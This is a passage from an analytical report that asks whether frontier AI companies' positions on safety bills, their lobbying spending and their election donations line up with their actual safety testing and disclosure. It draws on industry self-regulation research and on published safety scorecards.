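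The evidence on the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary program that encourages companies to adopt socially responsible policies, is also discouraging. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, examined whether members would keep their promises without monitoring or enforcement. *The United Nations global compact*, an analysis of the program's rules, concluded that the program had not yet been shown to be capable of producing across-the-board improvements beyond what members would have made anyway. Thrall (2021) adds that public bodies have little ability to monitor compliance with such initiatives because multinational companies are often complex.

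### What made pledges informative, and whether AI has it

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulate themselves. The institute has twice shared its own assessments with the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs have outside pressure and an impartial way of checking compliance. Responsible Care moved in this direction. An industry representative told Duke's student newspaper that by 2002 it had a mandatory security program with third-party verification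 (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

This advice is plausible but not well tested, because it rests on comparisons between a few programs that differed in many ways. The nuclear institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited competition among its members.

AI companies are only partly subject to outside verification. They write their own safety frameworks and system cards, and AI has no equivalent of the federal toxic-release data that King and Lenox used to measure every facility the same way, whether or not its owner had joined the program. The Illinois audits should help from 2028, but only where a company's own framework is strict.

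**Penalties** for AI companies are small. Unlike Responsible Care, SB 53 backs companies' own standards with fines, but the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer subject to the framework duty. Supporting the law doesn't change the fine, so a company that endorses SB 53 and then neglects safety risks extra damage only to its reputation, and only if someone notices. Dammann and Lawrence argue that fear of looking dishonest can be enough to keep careless companies from signing a pledge, but this works poorly where outsiders can't see what the company does.

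AI companies' endorsements of bills fall furthest short on the condition of **costly entry**. A company can endorse a bill without passing an inspection or spending anything on safety, just as chief executives could sign the Roundtable statement without doing either. Any cost comes later, if the bill passes.

AI does share one advantage with the nuclear industry, in that it has few frontier developers. They also have a common reputation to protect. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered unsafe. But when the whole industry suffers for one company's failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls this free riding. AI developers are probably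 more tempted to do this than nuclear companies were, because they compete directly for customers, and a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose some of them to a rival.

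## Recording what companies say about safety laws

Companies' positions on AI safety bills are easier to find than their positions on climate policy, which researchers studying lobbying often had to guess. California's legislature publishes lists of supporters and opponents, and many of the letters companies sent to officials are public. But a company can look friendlier or more hostile to regulation depending on which document an observer picks, and people disagree about what some of the letters mean. A fair comparison needs one rule for choosing and interpreting documents from all five companies, preferably set before anyone looks at how well the companies test their models.

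### Where companies state their positions

The best evidence of a company's position on a bill is the position it registers with the legislature. The company picks a category such as "support" or "oppose unless amended", and legislators can see its choice before they vote. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page that tracks the bill, reproduces the register for a July 2024 committee hearing, which lists Google under "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta under "Concerns". A record based only on that register would show OpenAI and Anthropic as silent, though both wrote letters about the bill within eight weeks.

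Registers can also be out of date. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before.

A signed letter gives reasons and often asks for amendments, so an observer can check whether the company changed its position after getting them. But the company chooses which clauses to discuss. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google, Meta and Microsoft sent long letters about SB 1047 but said little about its protections for whistleblowers. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow those protections. Its candor makes it look more hostile to them than the other companies, which may have disliked them just as much.

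Press accounts cannot replace the letters as a record of what each company said. The Markup quotes Google as warning that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, while a Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta.

Companies also send comments when a government asks for views, as the Trump administration did in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Google, Meta and OpenAI used their March comments to ask for federal preemption, according to a company-by-company comparison by the Future of Life Institute with evidence up to mid-2025. Meta warned that fragmented laws would make compliance harder, and OpenAI wanted a single national framework. Google asked for federal leadership on development standards, copyright and export controls. Anthropic's comment focused on other subjects, such as the government's capacity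 to test models, so researchers need other sources for its view of preemption. The government chooses the topic of a consultation, and a company writing to an administration that favors light regulation has a reason to emphasize what that administration will like.

Testimony puts an executive's statements on the record and lets legislators question the company, but hearings are often about AI in general rather than a specific bill. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. Senators learned that OpenAI wanted some kind of federal regulation, but not which bill it would accept.

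Official posts carry less weight because companies write them partly for customers, staff and journalists. On 12 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a post about a letter it had just sent to Governor Newsom. The post opens with a choice between "clear national standards" and a "patchwork of state rules". The word "patchwork" doesn't appear in the letter, which ends with OpenAI offering to consider being the first company to sign a "California Approach".

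An executive's own remarks are weaker evidence still, since the company can disown them. Trade association statements are the weakest, because an association speaks for many members and outsiders rarely learn which of them wanted the position. An association can also use language that a member might avoid. Meta registered only "Concerns" about SB 1047, but the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies called some of the bill's requirements "industry-killing" in a letter asking Newsom for a veto. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that includes Meta, hosts the letter on its website.

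### The positions, law by law

The table gives the best available evidence for each company, with the type of source and its date. "Associations" means trade groups with ties to the company.

| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Support if amended" (letter, July 2024); benefits "likely outweigh" costs (letter, Aug. 2024) | Opposed (letter, Aug. 2024) | "Oppose unless amended" (register, July 2024) | "Concerns"; associations opposed (register, July 2024) | No company position; Musk in favor (personal post, Aug. 2024) |
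| SB 53 | Supported (register, Sept. 2025) | Asked for other ways to comply, without naming the bill (letter, Aug. 2025) | Associations opposed unless amended (register, Sept. 2025) | Associations opposed unless amended (register, Sept. 2025); mild praise after the legislature passed it (company statement, 2025) | None found (register, Sept. 2025) |
| RAISE Act | Criticism from its policy chief (executive's remarks, 2025) | None found (outside comparison, mid-2025) | Associations opposed (letter and press report, 2025) | Associations opposed (letters, 2025) | None found (outside comparison, mid-2025) |
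| Illinois SB 315 | None found on the bill; favors independent assessors (policy paper, 2026) | None found on the bill; wants audits in every state law (essay, 2026) | None found on the bill; favors yearly audits (policy paper, 2026) | None found on the bill; no mention of audits (essay, 2026) | None found (Dec. 2026) |
| Federal preemption | Opposed (op-ed and lobbying, 2025); opposed unless the federal law is strong enough (policy paper, 2026) | Supported (comment, Mar. 2025); treats state laws as a bridge to a national standard (essay, 2026) | Supported (comment, Mar. 2025); no explicit position (policy paper, 2026) | Supported (comment, Mar. 2025) | None found (outside comparison, mid-2025) |
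| EU Code of Practice | Signed (signature, 2025) | Signed (signature, 2025) | Signed (signature, 2025) | Refused (announcement, 2025) | Signed the safety and security chapter only (signature, 2025) |

The Illinois row contains companies' views about audits, not their positions on the bill, SB 315. Most of these views come from a comparison of the main policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* found that Anthropic had the most detailed plan for keeping assessors independent, including assigning them to companies at random. Google wanted auditors to begin by checking only whether a company had followed its own process. These views suggest how each company might have felt about the audits in SB 315, but a company can praise audits in an essay and still object to a bill that requires them.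 Illinois also collects witness slips, forms on which people and organizations state their position on a bill before a hearing. A zero in this row would mean that a company took no position, so the entry should be blank unless the slips confirm that.

A developer that refused to sign the EU code still had to meet the AI Act's duties, so signing is more like joining the chemical industry's pledge than taking a position on a bill. The difference is that a regulator can check what the code's signatories do.

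### Disputed cases

**Anthropic and SB 1047.** On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "Support If Amended", but wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form. It wanted to limit state action before any harm occurred to cases where a developer failed to publish or follow a safety protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. It proposed that a developer share the liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a new state agency from the bill and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It promised to support the bill if they made all of its changes and left its position open if they made only some.

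Legislators made some of the amendments Anthropic had asked for. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The Future of Life Institute describes the letter as cautious support. There is a good case for calling it neutral, because Anthropic had promised its support only in return for the full set of amendments and did not declare support in the letter. A company can also think a bill is slightly better than nothing and still prefer to wait for a better one. A year later, in its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort, which fits neutrality better than support.

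Anthropic clearly supported SB 53, but its support applies to a particular version of the bill. In July 2025 the Assembly committee listed the bill's supporters and opponents, with no AI developer among the supporters, and proposed independent audits from 2030. Amendments dated 5 September removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Three days later Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement. It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

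Given these dates, Anthropic's endorsement is not evidence that it would have supported the July version, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was waiting for a weaker bill either. The September text matched much of what Anthropic had requested in 2024, including the 15-day deadline and the freedom of each company to write its own framework. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalize practices it already followed.

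**OpenAI and SB 53.** In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to consider a developer compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane did not mention SB 53, which was then before the Assembly.

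Some observers count the letter as opposition to the bill. A federal agreement might cover only tests of a model's national-security capabilities, as OpenAI's commitment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did. Such an agreement wouldn't necessarily require a company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California. If Newsom had accepted the proposal, a developer could have replaced its state-law duties with a voluntary arrangement. Lehane also warned against creating a version of California's environmental review law for AI, and OpenAI's post the next day blamed that law for making housing much harder to build.

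But Lehane didn't ask anyone to defeat the bill, and the September register doesn't list OpenAI among its supporters or opponents. The EU code has substantial requirements, and a company could reasonably want to avoid documenting the same work twice. The legislature adopted a narrower form of the idea. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office can accept federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute for some state duties if they are at least as strict. The letter is best read as an attempt to weaken whatever California passed, not as outright opposition to SB 53.

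**Google, Meta and their associations.** Neither company registered a position on SB 53, but CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, opposed it unless amended. Among other things, they objected that the bill exempted small developers whose models could be dangerous, and they wanted companies to have 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. The Future of Life Institute links both companies to opposition to the RAISE Act from CCIA and Tech:NYC, a New York trade group, and also links Meta to opposition from the AI Alliance.

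Companies sometimes disagree with their trade association and stay anyway, so an association's letter is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter. Ignoring associations would be worse, because any company could then avoid a record of opposition by letting its association send the letter. The number of associations opposing a bill shouldn't affect a company's record. Meta may have opposed the RAISE Act no more strongly than Google did, even though three groups representing Meta opposed it and only two representing Google did.

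Elon Musk's post on SB 1047 asked for the bill to pass, which Anthropic's August letter did not. Musk controlled xAI, so it would be odd to assume that the company disagreed. But the post should not be recorded as xAI's position, because the company itself didn't register one. Musk presented the post as his own view and cited more than 20 years of personal advocacy for AI regulation, most of it before xAI existed. Counting it would also mean counting other executives' remarks, including criticism of the RAISE Act by Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work. Anthropic's opposition to preemption can be counted because it didn't come only from a newspaper essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company also lobbied against the moratorium and later published the position in its own name.

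### What companies ask for in private

In June 2023 TIME reported on OpenAI's lobbying, based on documents obtained from the European Commission. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the reporting, OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations under the AI Act unless someone adapted them for specific uses. It also tried to delay transparency requirements and limit liability. A month earlier, Altman had suggested to senators that the government license powerful models.

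The two requests don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can want much more powerful future models to require licenses and still believe that current ones need lighter rules. But the public mostly heard OpenAI ask for more regulation, while European officials also heard its request for lighter rules.

Like OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied the EU. Google opposed classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk" and wanted the rules to apply to the companies that build products with them. Meta asked for exemptions for open-source models, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly criticized the EU's approach. The Future of Life Institute found no such lobbying by Anthropic or xAI, though xAI was founded in 2023, after the main arguments had begun. Google and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice, so a record that began in 2025 would show both as willing participants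 in European regulation.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. It gave no such advice to xAI, which it ranked far lower. When a company has made few safety commitments, it is hard to show that its policy positions contradict them.

Evidence of private lobbying is revealing, but it is a poor basis for scores because journalists get it through leaks and requests for official records, and they don't investigate every company equally. If this evidence lowered a company's score, OpenAI could rank below a rival that had lobbied just as hard without being discovered. It is better to record private lobbying separately and use it to check whether a company's public positions are believable.

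### A coding rule

To compare positions with safety practices, an analyst has to turn the positions into numbers. A simple rule uses four values:

- **+1** if the company, in its own name, asks for a safety law to pass or signs the EU code.
- **−1** if the company, in its own name, asks for the law's defeat, opposes it unless amended, or refuses to sign the code.
- **−0.5** if only an association that represents the company opposes the law.
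- **0** if the company is silent or takes no clear side, and no association opposes the law on its behalf.

A clear position in the company's own name overrides the position of its association. Remarks by executives count only if they are speaking for the company. Praise for a law doesn't count if the company offers it once the law is certain to pass. The signs are reversed for preemption, so a company gets −1 for supporting it unless the federal law would be at least as strict as the state laws it cancels.

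The scores below come from applying the rule to positions taken up to the end of 2025. Numbers in parentheses are defensible alternative scores for the disputed cases. The totals exclude these alternatives and the Illinois law.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption | EU code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 (+1) | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| xAI | 0 (+1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
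| OpenAI | −1 | 0 (−1) | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Google | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Meta | −0.5 (−1) | −0.5 (0) | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −3.5 |

The disputed cases matter less than the arguments about them might suggest. No combination of the alternatives changes the order, except that OpenAI can fall level with Google. The half point for associations is arbitrary, but giving their opposition full weight also leaves the order unchanged, and ignoring it only ties Google with OpenAI. (OpenAI's zeros assume that none of the associations that fought those bills represented it. An analyst should check each group's membership on the date of its letter.)

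Leaving out the EU code has a larger effect. Google loses its credit for signing and drops to −3, below Meta at −2.5. The totals also weight all laws equally, although we can infer less about a company from opposition to SB 1047, the strictest of them, than we could from opposition to SB 53.

The biggest problem is that a company can rank well by staying silent. xAI comes second although its only formal act was to sign one chapter of a voluntary code, and it ranks above OpenAI mainly because OpenAI stated its objections. Averaging scores over only the laws on which a company took its own position would make this worse, since xAI would have a perfect score from a single law. A better remedy is to report how many positions each total rests on. Anthropic took its own position on four of the five laws, Google and Meta on three each, and OpenAI on three, or four if the letter to Newsom counts.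 xAI took only one, which is too few to support a ranking.

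## Lobbying spending and election money as evidence

xAI scored well on public positions mainly by staying silent, and a record of money could fill such gaps. American law requires companies to report what they spend on federal lobbying even if they never announce a position, and it requires election committees to name their donors. Lobbying reports reveal little about which side a company is on. Election money does have a direction, but much of it comes from executives and investors, so an analyst has to decide how much of it to attribute to the company.

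### How to read a lobbying report

A company with its own lobbyists files a report with Congress every quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for October to December 2025 is typical:

- **Lines 1 and 7, registrant and client.** Both are OpenAI OpCo, LLC, because OpenAI is reporting on its own staff. An outside lobbying firm would put its own name on line 1 and OpenAI's on line 7.
- **Line 13, expenses.** OpenAI entered $890,000, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. This single figure covers every subject in the report.
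- **Line 15, issue codes.** OpenAI used three: CPI (computer industry), CPT (copyright) and SCI (science and technology).
- **Line 16, specific issues.** Under CPI the entry reads "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The other two entries are just as general, and none names a bill.
- **Line 17, contacts.** The lobbyists approached both houses of Congress on all three codes, the White House on two, and the Commerce and Labor departments on one.
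- **Line 18, lobbyists.** OpenAI named four.

The lobbying disclosure form has no line for what the company wanted. President Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws during the quarter this filing covers, but the filing doesn't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed the order or what they asked for.

Some lobbying reports name specific bills. ProPublica's database page *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that earlier reports of lobbying for the company named four bills by number. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 uses seven issue codes and names twelve numbered bills, including the Chip Security Act. But it describes each bill with a phrase such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed it. The report also repeats the same list under two codes, so counting mentions of a bill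 would count some of the work twice.

### What the companies spent

The table combines company filings with tallies by news organizations and watchdog groups.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $19.0 million (January–September) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $16.62 million | $6.5–7.7 million (January–June) |
| Anthropic | Less than $3.53 million | $3.53 million (January–June) |
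| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $2.22 million (January–June) |
| xAI | No separate figure | $190,000 (January–March), reported for X, Musk's social network |

The 2025 figures for Meta and OpenAI come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which summarizes a count by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Raw Story gives Alphabet's total from the same research. Anthropic's 2025 figure is an upper limit, because Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) gives first-quarter 2026 figures for four of the companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* adds second-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying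 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) adds a third-quarter figure for Meta. The figure for X comes from the advocacy group Tech Oversight.

Totals can vary with the counting method. Google's range is wide because its two quarterly figures add up to $7.7 million, while *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives about $6.5 million for the half-year. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, and the counts may not include the same ones.

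*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the totals in The Next Web add up to only $4.4 million. The difference probably comes from reports by outside lobbying firms. Adding those to a company's own report can count the same fees twice, so comparisons between companies should use a single tally.

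Google and Meta also lobby on much more than AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) mentions content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety. Rules for frontier models are probably a small part of either company's total, but outsiders can't calculate the share because the disclosure form doesn't divide spending by subject. Even Anthropic lobbies on more than safety laws. Its record spending in the first quarter of 2026 coincided with a dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and its next report included military procurement and "Acceptable Use Policy".

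Anthropic and OpenAI both set lobbying spending records in the first two quarters of 2026 while disagreeing about federal preemption. The dirtiest and cleanest firms also both spent heavily on climate lobbying. Lobbying totals therefore shouldn't raise or lower a company's position score.

State records matter because federal totals exclude state lobbying on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a California filing that it sponsors the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a ballot committee. A ballot committee is more informative than a lobbying report because it supports or opposes a known measure, but this one concerns children's safety, not catastrophic risk. An analyst would need New York's separate lobbying register to estimate what companies spent on the RAISE Act.

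### Election money

Two networks spent most of the AI industry's election money in 2026. Both include super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to campaign for light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, a rival network that campaigns for stronger safeguards, launched some months after Leading the Future.

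Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the second network. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and wrote that neither donation could be used to influence a candidate's election. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) does not reflect this restriction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

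Anthropic's donations to Public First Action can't be spent on influencing elections, but they can raise the amount the group may spend on elections from other donations. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that lawyers usually take the tax rules to mean that this kind of nonprofit must keep its election spending below half of its total spending. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the other $60 million came without restrictions, the group could spend just under $30 million of it on elections. If the group also spent $40 million from Anthropic on public education, its total would rise to $100 million and the limit to just under $50 million. Transformer raised the opposite concern,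 that the group had less money for campaigns than people had assumed. That would be the main effect if other donors gave little.

Meta is the simplest case, because it set up and funds its own political committees. They work mostly in state elections, so tallies of congressional races miss them.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic congressional primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

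By November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The most they spent on a candidate in a competitive general election was $4.8 million, from groups linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost, as did most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money is more likely to buy goodwill with a future member of Congress than to change the result.

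Launch announcements are a poor guide to what a committee will spend. The super PAC Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million and planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October it had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this routing broke disclosure rules.

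By late June, groups favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the primaries and their opponents had spent $22 million, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from Transformer. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, which is wrong about the primaries.

### Does the money match the positions?

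Anthropic's donations fit its stated position fairly well. It has asked for independent evaluation of dangerous models and for government power to block them, and it funds Public First, a group that wants stronger safeguards. One mismatch is that Anthropic's policy chief criticized the RAISE Act in 2025, but Public First later spent about $15 million supporting one of the law's authors. Spending by Meta's committees is consistent with its support for preemption and its associations' opposition to state bills.

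OpenAI is harder to assess. It says it funds no such committee. It took no known position on the RAISE Act, and in 2026 it described state laws as a bridge to a national standard. Leading the Future attacked a co-author of the RAISE Act and backed preemption even without an equivalent federal standard, according to Hashim and Irwin. Brockman therefore funded a harder line than the company's published one. The network wasn't consistent either, since it spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

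Brockman's gift shouldn't count as OpenAI's position, nor Amodei's $1 million as Anthropic's, for the same reason that Musk's post on SB 1047 didn't count as xAI's. But ignoring such gifts entirely would let a company leave unpopular spending to its executives. OpenAI is also linked to Leading the Future through Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs and signed its letter to Newsom. He helped found the network, according to Hashim and Irwin. Lehane's job is to represent OpenAI on policy, so his involvement is better evidence of what the company wants than a donation from an executive with other duties.

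The best solution is to list executives' money in a separate column and check whether counting it would change the ranking. If the campaign against Bores counted like a trade association's opposition to the RAISE Act, which subtracts half a point, OpenAI's total would fall from −1 to −1.5, still above Google's −2. Giving Anthropic half a point for Public First's support of Bores would extend its lead.

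### Are these sums costly signals?

Anthropic's $40 million is a large gift by the standards of political advocacy but small for the company. It had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), so the two donations equal about five hours of revenue at that rate. (It also made a net loss of $23.3 billion that quarter.)

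Such a gift could easily be a good investment. If $40 million raised a law's chance of passing by one percentage point, it would pay for itself if the law was worth at least $4 billion to the company, or about three weeks of revenue. Andreessen and Horowitz, donors on the other side, would likewise recover their combined $50 million if it made an outcome worth $5 billion to them and their firm one percentage point more likely. Like the advertising campaign in the signalling example, spending on this scale doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones, because both could afford it and profit from it.

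Some of the laws Anthropic wants would also benefit it in ways unrelated to its own safety practice. In its July announcement, Anthropic asks for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Both would mainly hurt competitors, especially Chinese ones. In a newspaper column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) goes further and argues that big companies don't need to capture AI regulation because they write it.

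That argument is weaker for the rest of the announcement. Anthropic also asks for civil penalties and for government power to slow or block a dangerous model, which could apply to its own products. Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, so a blocked release would be very expensive. A careless company would have more reason to fear such a law, since its models would be more likely to fail the tests. The donations are evidence of care only to the extent that they make this law more likely.

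## Measuring safety testing and disclosure

To tell whether a company's positions and donations are evidence that it is careful about safety, an analyst needs a separate measure of what the company does about the risks of its models. Several outside groups publish scorecards that rate companies on the same list of safety indicators, but much of the evidence still comes from the companies themselves.

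### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies from system cards, safety frameworks, research papers, news reports and safety benchmarks (standard tests of how models behave). They also surveyed each company, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts then reviewed it and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best.

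The graders decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
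| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

The overall scores are more reliable than the overall letter grades, because the institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale, and the institute seems to round down, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 should be a C.

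Risk assessment is the domain closest to safety testing, because it covers tests that companies ran on their current flagship models rather than promises. Its indicators include dangerous-capability evaluations, how companies get a model to show its full ability in those evaluations, and testing by outsiders before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+. The institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead for its broader set of tests and more varied outside testers. Graders found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its model could help automate AI research.

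A human uplift trial measures how much more harm people could do with a model than without it. None of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run one on the flagship model the institute examined. Almost none had independent experts review its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their outside testers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that people question both the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

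### Ratings of frameworks and transparency

The nonprofit SaferAI rates only what companies write in their safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it assigns responsibility. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for a detailed commitment, with "we may consider" earning less than "we will".

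Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The scores are low because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. If a company copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks, it would score 51%.

Anthropic's one-point lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Across the other three areas, OpenAI averaged about 33% and Anthropic 29%. The paper rates Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its public ratings, most recently in July 2026, so individual scores may have changed.

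*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures companies' openness, much of which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its 100 indicators include disclosures about training data and environmental impact. The 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, well below the previous year, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. Stanford HAI's longer article, also titled *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, gives xAI's score as 14, among the lowest in the index's history. xAI disclosed nothing about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

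### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, share information about risks and publish reports on what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for an indicator if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it did what it promised.

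OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The mean was 52% in the published abstract by Wang and colleagues, but 53% in the text of the paper. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored at least 60%. xAI never made the commitments, so it has no score. The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%.

Companies that signed early tended to score higher, the opposite of the pattern at the Business Roundtable. But the first seven signers included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. Those six probably had more staff to do the work and write it up, so early signing may not indicate greater commitment.

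A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored no companies outside the agreement, and OpenAI might have published the same documents without it. They point out that companies had promised to publish only some of this information, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise privately.

### Policy positions inside the safety score

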